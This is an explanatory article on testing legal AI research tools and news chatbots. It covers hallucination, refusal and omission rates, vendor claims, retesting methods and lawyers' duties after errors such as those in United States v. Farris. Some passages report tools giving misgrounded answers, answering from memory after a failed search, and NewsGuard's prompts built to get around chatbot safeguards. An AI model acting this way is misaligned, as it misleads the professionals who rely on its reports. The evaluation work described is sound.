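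A buyer can usually tell whether an incomplete answer comes from a narrow collection or a failed search by looking up the controlling case by name in the vendor's ordinary search. If the case isn't there, the collection is too narrow for the question. If it is there, the AI tool's search probably missed it, although the model may have received the case and not used it. Published tests rarely include this check, so a high refusal rate may reflect what the vendor licensed or chose to include more than how well the software works.

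### What the vendors promised

The vendors' claims about hallucination sound alike but cover different things:

| Company | Promise | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | Linked citations are "hallucination-free" | A link to a document that doesn't exist |
| Thomson Reuters | Retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" | Frequent made-up cases or statutes |
| Casetext | CoCounsel answers from known, reliable sources "or not to answer at all" | Any invented answer |

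The LexisNexis promise is the easiest to keep because it doesn't cover what an answer says about the document it cites. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real case by a different judge. After the study appeared, LexisNexis was fairly open about this limit, telling customers that "our promise to you is not perfection" and that they should check any citation without a link.

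The Thomson Reuters promise came from Dahn, in an interview with LawSites. Dahn was talking about the Westlaw tool, and mainly about made-up case names and statutes. The first version of the Stanford study compared the quotation with results from a different product, Ask Practical Law AI, and used a much broader definition of hallucination. A tool that rarely invents cases could still misstate the law in a third of its answers, so both the claim and the later Westlaw result could be roughly true.

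Casetext's 2023 promise is the most ambitious because it covers the whole answer and includes declining to answer when there isn't enough evidence. Testing it would require both answerable questions and questions the tool should decline.

Nobody at Stanford tested that promise directly. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext for $650 million in 2023 and, according to Magesh and colleagues, built out the Westlaw tool after the purchase. That tool gave false or misgrounded responses more often than incomplete ones, so it didn't always decline when it lacked support. But Artificial Lawyer was still trying in 2024 to learn how much of the tool was Casetext's technology, so we can't assume the result applies to CoCounsel.

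A tool restricted to trusted sources can still misstate them. In a trial run, Ask Practical Law AI stated that the "undue burden" test still applied in abortion cases, citing three of its publisher's articles. All three discussed the Supreme Court's overruling of the decisions behind that test, and one had the "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

### The Vals study of October 2025

Vals AI, the company behind *Legal Research Bench*, also tests finished products. Its *VLAIR* (2025) used 200 questions on US law, which law firms contributed along with reference answers. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered the questions in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm also answered them and could use any research tool without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them.

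The overall score gave 50% of the weight to accuracy, 40% to "authoritativeness" (whether the response cited relevant and valid sources) and 10% to "appropriateness" (whether a lawyer could send it to a colleague or client). The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On authoritativeness, the legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%, which Vals AI attributes to the legal products' own databases. On accuracy they were almost level, according to the figures in LawSites:

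| Participant | Accuracy | No response at all | Reported that it couldn't find the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% | 4 | 0 |
| Alexi | 80% | 0 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 80% | 0 | 8 |
| Midpage | 79% | 3 | 8 |
| Lawyers | 71% | – | – |

These percentages aren't comparable with the Stanford ones. "Accuracy" here is an average of marks from 0 to 3, and a response with minor factual errors can earn 2. A tool that made a small error in every answer could score 67%, but the Stanford graders would have labelled all its answers hallucinated.

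The rubric also favors guessing over not answering. A wrong answer and no response both get 0 for accuracy, but a wrong answer can still earn points on the other two criteria. A tool that cites the right case but misreads it could in principle earn full marks for its sources and presentation, for a total of 50%, while a tool that returns nothing gets 0.

Graders also gave partial credit for some non-answers. On a question about campaign contribution limits, ChatGPT only suggested checking the Federal Election Commission's website or other official sources, but it still got an average of half a point, for what Vals AI calls "unknown reasons". At other times ChatGPT said it couldn't find a judgment or a law and then answered from memory, so some of the eight responses counted as non-answers did attempt an answer.

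It's unclear whether the accuracy scores include non-answers, because Vals AI describes the scores as results for questions where the products "were able to provide a response". If they count non-answers as zeros, Midpage averaged about 84% on the questions it answered (79% × 200/189). The scores are so close that this would move Midpage from last to level with or slightly ahead of the other three.

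In its press release, Alexi used the same numbers to advertise a "99% response rate" and a non-response rate four times higher for ChatGPT. The arithmetic is right, but the difference could be due to chance, since Alexi left two questions unanswered and ChatGPT left eight.

The result that got the most attention was that AI scored higher than lawyers at legal research on this rubric, but the lawyers seem to have lost many of their marks by leaving things out. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations and trade associations. The lawyers gave the basic definition and one court ruling but didn't explain the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products did explain them and scored at least 80%. Yet the lawyers had fewer scores of zero overall. Vals AI thinks they lost marks for short answers that omitted parts of the reference answer.

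Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that on a question about securities sales through an unlicensed broker, the lawyers scored 100% and the AI products scored between 3% and 80%. Some of the products treated it as a question about real estate. The article adds that the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send back weak answers.

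One of the published comparisons is also inconsistent. Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, their average margin was 9 points. Those margins imply an overall gap of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the overall scores differ by only 5 to 9 points. Vals AI must have calculated the margins on some other basis, so the 31-point figure is best ignored.

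The more serious limitation is that Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt in. vLex, which makes a research tool called Vincent AI, agreed to take part and then withdrew, saying that the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise AI tools. LexisNexis had already withdrawn Lexis+ AI from Vals AI's February 2025 report, which covered tasks such as summarising documents but not legal research.

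A vendor is more likely to withdraw after a bad result than a good one, so the published scores probably overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group. Vendors may also have more innocent reasons to stay out. Three months passed between the test and the report, and Artificial Lawyer notes that vendors have complained about such delays before. It also suggests that large companies have more to lose, because losing to a start-up by even one point would be embarrassing. Whatever the reasons, the study provides no evidence about the products that most US lawyers use for research. Vals AI also discloses a customer relationship with at least one participant.

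### Fifty-state surveys

The Vals participants had particular trouble with questions that covered several states. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer was three, and none of the legal products found Colorado, whose law had recently been repealed. This is only one question, but a much larger test has since found the same weakness in the big vendors' products.

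In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular state has a particular unemployment insurance rule. They tested Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys, the survey feature in Lexis+ AI's Protégé assistant, and STARA, a research system that some of the team had helped build. In the table, precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of existing rules that it found.

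| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI with Protégé | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial tools failed in opposite ways. For example, the US Department of Labor listed 38 states that have an alternative way to calculate eligibility for people who earned too little in the standard period. Lexis+ AI named only 15 of them, plus four others, while Westlaw's tool named 37, plus 12 others. A lawyer could find the Westlaw errors by reading the cited statutes, but to find the Lexis omissions, she would have to do her own research on the states that weren't listed.

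Afane and colleagues counted a state that was missing from the Lexis list as a "no". Most users would read the list the same way, but this scoring gave the tool credit for leaving out a state without the rule, whether or not it had found any evidence about that state. The published error counts imply that "no" was the correct answer to about 60% of the questions in the original key, so a tool that never named a state would have scored about 60% on accuracy, close to the 64% for Lexis+ AI. Recall is a better measure of a survey tool than accuracy, provided precision is reported with it.

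Results also depended on how the researchers used each product. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so they had to cut most of the context from their questions, while Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000. They also asked Lexis+ AI 24 questions twice. Its accuracy was 66% when it surveyed every state at once and 83% when it covered three at a time, and half of its answers changed. A buyer who reads that a product scored 64% should find out which feature and setting produced that score.

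The answer key also had gaps. It came from a compilation that takes government attorneys more than six months to produce, and STARA found 181 rules that weren't in it, of which 135 proved to be real. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%, but the team didn't recheck all of the commercial tools' errors, so that figure isn't comparable with their 58% and 64%. The team did check every tool on three questions, where only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were right. A corrected key would therefore probably not have helped Westlaw's tool much, and it would have included more rules that Lexis+ AI could miss.

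STARA searched only statutes, so it missed rules on part-time work that Utah, Oregon and Nevada set out in regulations or policy documents. It also missed some rules that were in the statutes, because a keyword filter used to save computing time had removed them for their unusual wording.

### Other tests from 2026

Much of the other recent evidence about named products comes from the companies that sell them. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes experienced attorneys reviewing CoCounsel Legal, the current Thomson Reuters assistant, on 50 complex tasks. The tasks came from Thomson Reuters' own benchmark, and Alexander is the company's vice president for CoCounsel's reliability. Ju's *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, on the Thomson Reuters website, offers an "objective" comparison of CoCounsel Legal with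 Clio, Lexis+ with Protégé, Claude and ChatGPT. These tests deserve less weight than independent ones because a vendor, even one that tests carefully, chooses the tasks and decides whether to publish.

Harvey, a legal AI start-up, took part in the February 2025 Vals report, but it didn't cover legal research. Magesh and colleagues noted in 2024 that access to newer products such as Harvey's was even more restricted than access to the Westlaw and Lexis tools, which makes the newer products especially hard to test independently.

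Users sometimes run small tests of their own. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that experienced New Jersey public defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a general RAG tool that had a small set of relevant briefs, and found problems in 66% of its outputs. One strength of the test is that the queries came from people who do the work. But the 66% includes hallucinations, misread legal context, and outputs that were incomplete, too long or unrelated to the question, so it doesn't measure how often the tool left something out.

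The newest Vals test covers legal help for members of the public. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reported in November that Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures gave 23 AI models 252 scenarios involving civil legal problems in six states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the models could search the web and ask follow-up questions. An automated grader scored each exchange against criteria written by experts.

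The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for directing people to a specific service, such as a local legal aid office or a court's self-help centre. Instead, 21 of the 23 models mentioned a national directory in at least 70% of their final responses. A directory is a true and relevant answer, but the person still has to work out which office serves their area. The best model, Qwen 3.8 Max, met 76% of all the criteria, and none reached the 80% that Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact. Vals AI tested models rather than legal research products, and didn't measure whether anyone got help.

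As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 Stanford study on the current products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a July review of research on legal AI, cites one study of errors in commercial research tools and finds that evaluations appear slowly while the products change quickly. It also describes a study in which law professors generally preferred AI answers to those of other professors, but notes that preference is a poor measure of reliability. Afane and colleagues did test newer Westlaw and Lexis features, but on a narrower task and without separating refusals from false answers. LLRX, a web journal on legal research, notes that the Stanford study covers neither CoCounsel nor Protégé. The study's hallucination rates of 17% and 33% therefore describe products as they were in spring 2024, even when a recent article quotes them.

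## Retesting a tool after it changes

Test results for an AI research tool can go out of date within months, because the vendor may replace the language model, change the search, or lower the confidence threshold for answering. Users may see no sign of these changes. For example, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the free version of ChatGPT in May and June 2025, when it ran on GPT-4o. By the time they published the results in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) that October, the free version ran on GPT-5.

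An update can also make a tool both more accurate and less safe. If the new version answers questions that the old one declined, some of the extra answers will be right and some false, so the rates of correct and false answers both rise. The vendor could truthfully announce the gain in accuracy, and a firm that checked only accuracy would miss the increase in false answers.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

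To catch this, a tester needs to put the same questions to both versions and compare the labels question by question:

1. While the old version is still running, ask it every question in a private set, and save the full responses with the date and settings. Once the vendor has replaced it, there is usually no way to get it back.
2. After the update, ask the same questions in the same words with the same settings.
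3. Check whether the right answer to any question changed between the two runs.
4. Shuffle the two sets of responses together and have the same people grade them without knowing which version wrote which.
5. Count how many questions moved from each label to each other label.

The questions should stay private because vendors fix the failures they hear about. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked AI products about false stories spread by foreign governments. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the failed queries NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary, and Google has updated some of its responses. Those questions are now a poor guide to how either product handles a question its developers haven't seen.

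The third step matters even for simple questions. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all told the EBU's testers that Francis was the pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The EBU told its graders to judge each response by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it, which is a good rule for legal answers as well.

Grading the two sets of responses together protects against a change in the graders. The Stanford graders disagreed on about one response in seven, so a stricter grader in the second round could easily make the product look worse.

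### An example with 200 questions

Suppose a firm tests both versions of a tool on 200 questions, and all the incomplete responses are refusals (the figures are invented):

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 130 (65%) | 40 (20%) | 30 (15%) |
| New version | 150 (75%) | 5 (2.5%) | 45 (22.5%) |

The simplest explanation is that 35 refusals became answers and no other answers changed. If so, 20 of the 35 new answers are accurate and 15 are false, an error rate of 43%. The old version's error rate on the questions it answered was only 19% (30/160), so many of its refusals were apparently on questions it should have declined.

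If an accurate answer scores 1 point and a false one loses $k$ points, the update adds $20 - 15k$ points, so the new version is better only if $k$ is below 20/15, or about 1.33. If each refusal also loses $r$ points, the limit rises to $1.33 + 2.33r$. For the lawyer in the earlier example, whose $k$ was 4 and $r$ was 0.1, the limit is about 1.57, so the old version is better for her.

The same totals could hide much more movement:

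| Old label | Now accurate | Now incomplete | Now hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (130) | 112 | 1 | 17 |
| Incomplete (40) | 28 | 3 | 9 |
| Hallucinated (30) | 10 | 1 | 19 |

In the second case, the new version gives false answers to 17 questions that the old one got right. The score is the same as in the first case, where the vendor could restore the old threshold for declining. Here, though, something has probably gone wrong with the search or the model, and the firm should read those 17 responses to see whether they share a subject. If they do, lawyers who had learned to trust the tool on that subject need a warning.

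### Testing whether the change exceeds chance

Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, so some labels will change even if the vendor does nothing. McNemar's test is the usual way to allow for this. It uses only the questions whose labels changed, and checks whether they changed in one direction more often than chance would explain.

For false answers, let $b$ be the number of questions that became false and $c$ the number that stopped being false. If the update made no difference, each change was equally likely to go either way. When $b$ is larger than $c$, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

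$$P = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

In the simple case, 15 answers became false and none stopped being false. A split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 16,000 tries. In the second case, 26 answers became false and 11 stopped being false, which gives a $P$ of about 0.02 and is still reasonable evidence that the update raised the rate of false answers.

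If the firm had used a different set of 200 questions for each version, it could have compared only the totals. For 30 and 45 false answers out of 200, that comparison gives a p-value of about 0.055, which many people would treat as inconclusive. Reusing the questions therefore makes a test more sensitive without adding more questions. But the calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so five versions of one question about the same statute shouldn't count as five.

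It is harder to show which version is better overall. In the simple case with $k = 1$, the new version gains 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 17. The new version would be clearly better only for a penalty below about 0.7, and the old one only for a penalty above about 2.9. A firm whose penalty lies between those figures would need to test more questions, or could reasonably choose a version on other grounds.

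Few firms can grade 200 responses every month, and they may not know when an update has happened. A firm can check for one by re-asking ten questions that the tool used to decline. In this example, the new version declines only five of the original 40, so at least five of the ten would now get an answer. The firm would notice that without grading anything, and it would be a good reason to run the full test. This check wouldn't detect an update that made the answers worse without changing the refusals, so the firm should also re-ask a few questions that the tool used to get right.

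### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

The main published examples of repeat testing come from news. NewsGuard tests ten or eleven leading chatbots on ten false claims currently spreading online. Its researchers write three prompts for each claim: a neutral one, one that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). A response can repeat the claim, debunk it or do neither.

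| Month | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The first row comes from NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) and the last from its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The share of debunks was calculated by subtraction.

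Over that year, the chatbots changed in the same way as the invented tool. They stopped declining to answer, and the 31 percentage points of non-responses became 17 points of false claims and 14 points of debunks. The August 2025 results are therefore better only if a false claim does less than about 0.82 times (14/17) as much harm as a debunk does good. For someone trying to follow the news, a false claim probably does more harm than that.

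NewsGuard's publicity doesn't make the trade-off very clear. NewsGuard (2025) announced in a press release headline that the "average fail rate doubles", but the company had previously counted non-responses as failures too, and by that measure the rate fell from 49% to 35%. The release explains this further down. NewsGuard also sells data for improving AI models, so it has some interest in alarming results.

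A bigger problem is that the claims change every month, so nobody can track individual questions. The rate of false claims rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July's rate may have been low because fewer fast-moving stories left fewer new falsehoods without a published correction. With only ten claims, a single hoax that fooled every chatbot would add ten points to the rate. June's 330 responses, of which NewsGuard (2025) found 94 false, are therefore much weaker evidence than responses to 330 separate questions would be.

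The fall in non-responses is more convincing, since the rate fell in each of the later tests, but its cause is uncertain. NewsGuard attributes it to web search, which let the chatbots find recent news and also the propaganda sites that copy each other's false stories. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), though, developers had also updated the chatbots to decline fewer prompts, and several of the underlying models were new. Some of the non-responses that disappeared may also have been safety refusals, because a third of the prompts were malicious. Isolating the effect of search would require asking the same questions with search on and off, as Xie and colleagues did with questions on other subjects.

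NewsGuard has run its audits quarterly in 2026. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a false claim rate of more than 28% across 11 chatbots in January. The drop from 35% in August 2025 is well within the range of the monthly swings. The public summary for January does not include a non-response rate, and the one for May includes no rates at all.

In the July 2026 test with NPR, six chatbots with web access debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. That is better than the August 2025 result, but it doesn't show that chatbots have improved, because the newer test was easier in at least two ways. It had no malicious prompts, and some of the stories were seven months old, so fact-checkers had time to respond. NPR also used different labels and didn't publish a separate count of refusals.

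The study found that Bing showed an AI summary for fewer than half of the 30 queries, while Google showed one for all but three. Yet Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story most of the time, while Google's mostly succeeded. Bing evidently wasn't screening out the questions that its summaries would get wrong.

### The BBC and EBU tests of news answers

The BBC and EBU studies suggest the opposite. In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and its journalists graded 362 responses. In the second round, in May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the same four assistants 30 common questions, such as why the US had bombed Yemen. They took the questions from audience searches, asked them in 14 languages, and told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. In all, 271 journalists graded responses.

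Of 2,709 responses to the common questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. The most common issues were sourcing (31% of responses), accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The assistants refused 17 of the full set of 3,113 questions, which included some added by individual broadcasters. The EBU compares this 0.5% refusal rate with 3% in the BBC's first round, and suggests that assistants have become more willing to answer, whether or not they can answer well.

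But the international results aren't comparable with the first round, and the BBC's own results don't show a trade of refusals for errors:

| BBC responses | December 2024 (362) | May–June 2025 (237) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 13 | 1 |
| Any significant issue | 51% | 37% |
| Significant issue with accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Significant issue with context | 22% | 13% |

Gemini made 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none in the BBC's second round. Its rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, the largest improvement of the four assistants. ChatGPT and Perplexity, which had hardly refused anything before, didn't improve on accuracy. Gemini thus became both more willing to answer and more accurate, presumably because its model or its search had improved.

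The BBC's method also changed between the rounds. The BBC moved from paid to free versions of three of the assistants, which probably made the second results worse. It also had to choose the questions further in advance, so fewer of them covered fast-moving stories, which probably made the results better. The fall in the overall rate of significant issues is too large to be due to chance if the responses are independent, but the fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance.

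There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure from 2025.

### The Tow Center's test of citation searches

In early 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, gave eight AI search engines 200 excerpts each from news articles and asked them to identify the source of each one. Columbia Journalism Review's report on the test, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, concludes that all eight are bad at citing news. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ChatGPT Search was the only one to answer all 200 queries, getting 28% completely right and 57% completely wrong. Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%.

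ChatGPT's result is what we would expect from a tool that never declines a hard question. But the Tow Center compared different products at one time, and those products differ in much more than their willingness to answer, so the test can't show what happens when a single product stops declining hard questions.

The Next Web said in May 2026 that the numbers "have not improved", but its evidence was a summary of another study, which found four chatbots still unreliable on news. Nobody appears to have rerun the Tow Center's 200 queries on the current products. Even if someone did, better results might not show general improvement, because the excerpts have been public long enough for vendors to have fixed those particular failures.

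## Acting on an incomplete answer in professional work

Even when a tool scores well in testing, its user still has to decide what to do with each response. How much an incomplete response harms her depends mostly on whether she can see that something is missing.

A refusal is usually the least harmful failure. A lawyer who gets one loses the few minutes she spent asking, then does the search she would have done without the tool.

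When a claim has no citation, a lawyer who wants to rely on it has to find its source. That takes a minute or two for a familiar rule. If the claim is wrong, it can take longer than a fresh search, because the lawyer may be looking for a case that doesn't exist or one that a higher court has overruled, like the Missouri decision behind an exception to the equity clean-up doctrine that Westlaw gave without a citation. Removing a bad citation also doesn't repair the claim it supported. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon found that deleting fake cases while leaving the statements of law in place corrected nothing, and called it a coverup. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, puts the total financial penalty in that case, including any fee awards, at $110,204.

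A silent omission does no immediate harm. A lawyer whose research tool misses a case may learn of it only when her opponent cites it, after her client has turned down a good settlement, or she may never learn of it. According to Vaquill, the legal AI company Harvey said that a report on a business deal that finds eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete" rather than 80% useful. That seems right, mainly because the report looks finished, so the client doesn't know to pay someone to find the other two risks.

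### What a useful refusal contains

A bare "I cannot answer that" leaves the lawyer to start from nothing. A better refusal has four parts, shown here for the Florida worker's medical-leave question (the wording is an illustration):

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What the tool searched | Opinions of the Eleventh Circuit and the Florida federal district courts, up to November 30, 2026 |
| What was missing | No Eleventh Circuit opinion in the results states the causation standard |
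| The nearest authorities | Two district court rulings that applied a motivating-factor test, neither of which binds other judges |
| Where to look next | Eleventh Circuit cases on the retaliation section of the Act, and later cases that cite the two rulings |

A lawyer with this response could probably find *Lapham* fairly quickly. Without the words "in the results", the second row would be a claim about the law.

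When a research tool refuses to answer, the reason it gives should come from its own records. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* used a small model to write refusals as training examples. The model was instructed to acknowledge the question, explain why the retrieved text was insufficient, and indicate which further sources would settle it. That's a good outline, but the prompt contained only the question, not the retrieved text, so the model had to make up the explanation. A lawyer given an invented reason might look in the wrong place for the answer.

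*PassiveQA* (2026) describes a safer design, in which ordinary code first picks the reason an answer is incomplete and the language model then only puts that reason into words. The question may be too vague, the collection may have related material that doesn't connect to the question, or the collection may lack the necessary information. The distinction helps a lawyer because she should try a different search when related material exists, and a different database when it doesn't.

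A tool can also suggest a different question that it can answer. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a system for business data that asks for missing details one at a time and, if that fails, suggests related questions within its scope. A legal tool might offer to list the tests that Florida's district courts have applied. A busy lawyer might then mistake the answer to this easier question for the answer to her own. Participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) also wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing, although they were complaining about safety refusals in conversations about mental health.

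When an AI agent runs the searches and reports back, it is the first to read a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents with a search tool that could refuse. For two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, a refusal with an explanation cut hallucinated answers by 84% without lowering accuracy on answerable questions. It helped little with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory instead. The paper recommends putting the instruction in those models' system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes. Otherwise, a lawyer could receive a confident answer with no sign that the search behind it had failed.

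### How people react to refusals

People seem to dislike refusals more than answers they suspect are wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, with true or false answers. Most participants saw refusals in place of some answers. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and the accuracy of answers on a similar scale. They rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

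An explanation helped only when refusals were rare:

| | Satisfaction without an explanation | Satisfaction with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 questions | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals in 18 questions | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. The explanations were also very short, stating only that the system had found too little information or conflicting information. They didn't suggest a next step, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a refusal with all four parts.

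Participants rated a system's answers as equally accurate whether or not it sometimes refused to answer, so a vendor can't expect users to take refusals as a sign that the tool's other answers are more careful. Refusals also didn't lower the overall rating of the system, except among people with a strong dislike of uncertainty.

The participants were members of the public answering general questions with nothing at stake. Lawyers who could lose a case might well be more grateful for a refusal. Still, a firm that chose a tool based on its lawyers' satisfaction with each response could choose one that guesses. Nahar and colleagues make a similar point about training models on human preferences.

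There is less evidence about other kinds of incomplete answer. An earlier experiment, cited by Nahar and colleagues, found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a model's answers and less likely to rely on them. Nobody seems to have tested how professionals react when one claim in an otherwise well-cited answer has no citation.

### The lawyer's duties

Most U.S. states model their ethics rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules. ABA Formal Opinion 512 applied these rules to generative AI in July 2024. One of the clearest court decisions on the subject since then is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), which concerned two briefs prepared with CoCounsel, the Thomson Reuters assistant.

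Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky, was appealing a client's sentence in a drug case. A member of his staff uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, which drafted the main brief, and Howe then spent six hours adding to it. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although all the sources were real. They also found a claim that the court had reversed a sentence increase in an earlier case, when it had upheld the increase. Howe, who had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, admitted that he hadn't checked the draft properly. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal, and referred the matter for possible discipline.

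A single case can't show how often CoCounsel makes such errors, and Howe used it for drafting rather than to answer a research question. But the court's reasoning about a lawyer's duties also applies to research.

Rule 1.1 requires competence. According to the Sixth Circuit, lawyers should not use a technology without knowing how it can contribute to mistakes, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Opinion 512 is more relaxed, saying that a tool made for lawyers "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer has good experience with it. A commentary in the National Law Review calls this guidance wrong. The criticism seems justified at least for omissions, because a lawyer rarely finds out which cases a tool missed, so her experience will make the tool look more complete than it is.

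A competent lawyer also doesn't treat "no authority found" as proof that none exists. Suppose binding authority exists for 80% of the questions she asks, and the tool finds it three times in four (both figures are invented). Over 100 questions, the tool will find nothing on 40, including 20 where no authority exists and 20 where the tool missed it. If she told her client that no court had ruled whenever the tool found nothing, she would be wrong half the time.

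If a second search also finds three in four authorities, and its failures are unrelated to those of the first, it would recover 15 of the 20 missed authorities. She would then be wrong on 5 of the remaining 25 questions, or 20%. Two searches of the same collection with similar words tend to miss the same cases, so the second should use another method, such as a legal treatise or a citator, which lists the later decisions that cite a case.

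Rule 5.3 covers the supervision of staff who are not lawyers. The Sixth Circuit held that Howe fell short by relying on "staff" instead of having a lawyer oversee the AI's work. This doesn't necessarily mean that every signing lawyer must check each citation personally. In an opinion discussed by ComplexDiscovery, another judge, Glickman, thought that expectation unreasonable, but added that supervisors may be accountable if they have neglected training and oversight. An assistant asked to verify a list of citations can confirm all of them without noticing that a case is missing, so a supervisor should also ask what searches the assistant ran.

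A lawyer can break Rule 3.3, which requires candour toward the court, with a brief in which every sentence is true. Suppose the Florida worker's lawyer knows about *Lapham* but argues for the motivating-factor test and cites only the district court rulings that used it. If the employer's lawyer doesn't cite *Lapham*, the worker's lawyer must disclose it to the court, though she can still argue that it doesn't apply. Rule 3.3(a)(2) forbids lawyers from knowingly failing to disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction that the other side has not cited. A comment to Minnesota's version of the rule, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, says that failing to disclose something is sometimes "the equivalent of an affirmative misrepresentation".

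If the tool missed *Lapham* and she never heard of it, she hasn't broken Rule 3.3(a)(2), which covers only authority the lawyer knows of. But she may have failed in her duties of competence and diligence. In the ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* (2019), the ethics specialist Jan Jacobowitz treats awareness of adverse authority as part of both duties.

It is hard to prove that a lawyer knew of an adverse case. The same article describes an Alaska lawyer whose knowledge of a leading case he failed to cite was hard to dispute, because he had been the attorney of record in it. Research tools could make proof easier, since a saved search may show that the adverse case was in the results. It is less clear whether a lawyer "knows" of a case that appeared on her screen but that she never opened, and courts may have to decide.

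### What the record of court cases leaves out

The best-known record of AI errors in court is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It had 1,455 entries in May 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), from the non-profit Free Law Project, reports that the database had passed 2,000 entries by November and that more than 800 of them involved licensed lawyers. Most of the others involve people representing themselves.

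Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving a lawyer from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. The growth may be slowing, since Charlotin told Scientific American that the number of decisions worldwide had levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter. Of the 587 entries in Vaquill's count, 116 record a professional sanction, and many of the others record only a warning. Most of the entries don't identify the AI tool, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, so *Farris* is not an isolated case.

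The database almost certainly undercounts omissions. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Its labels include "fabricated", "false quotes", "misrepresented" and "outdated advice". A brief that left out the controlling case but contained nothing false would normally be excluded.

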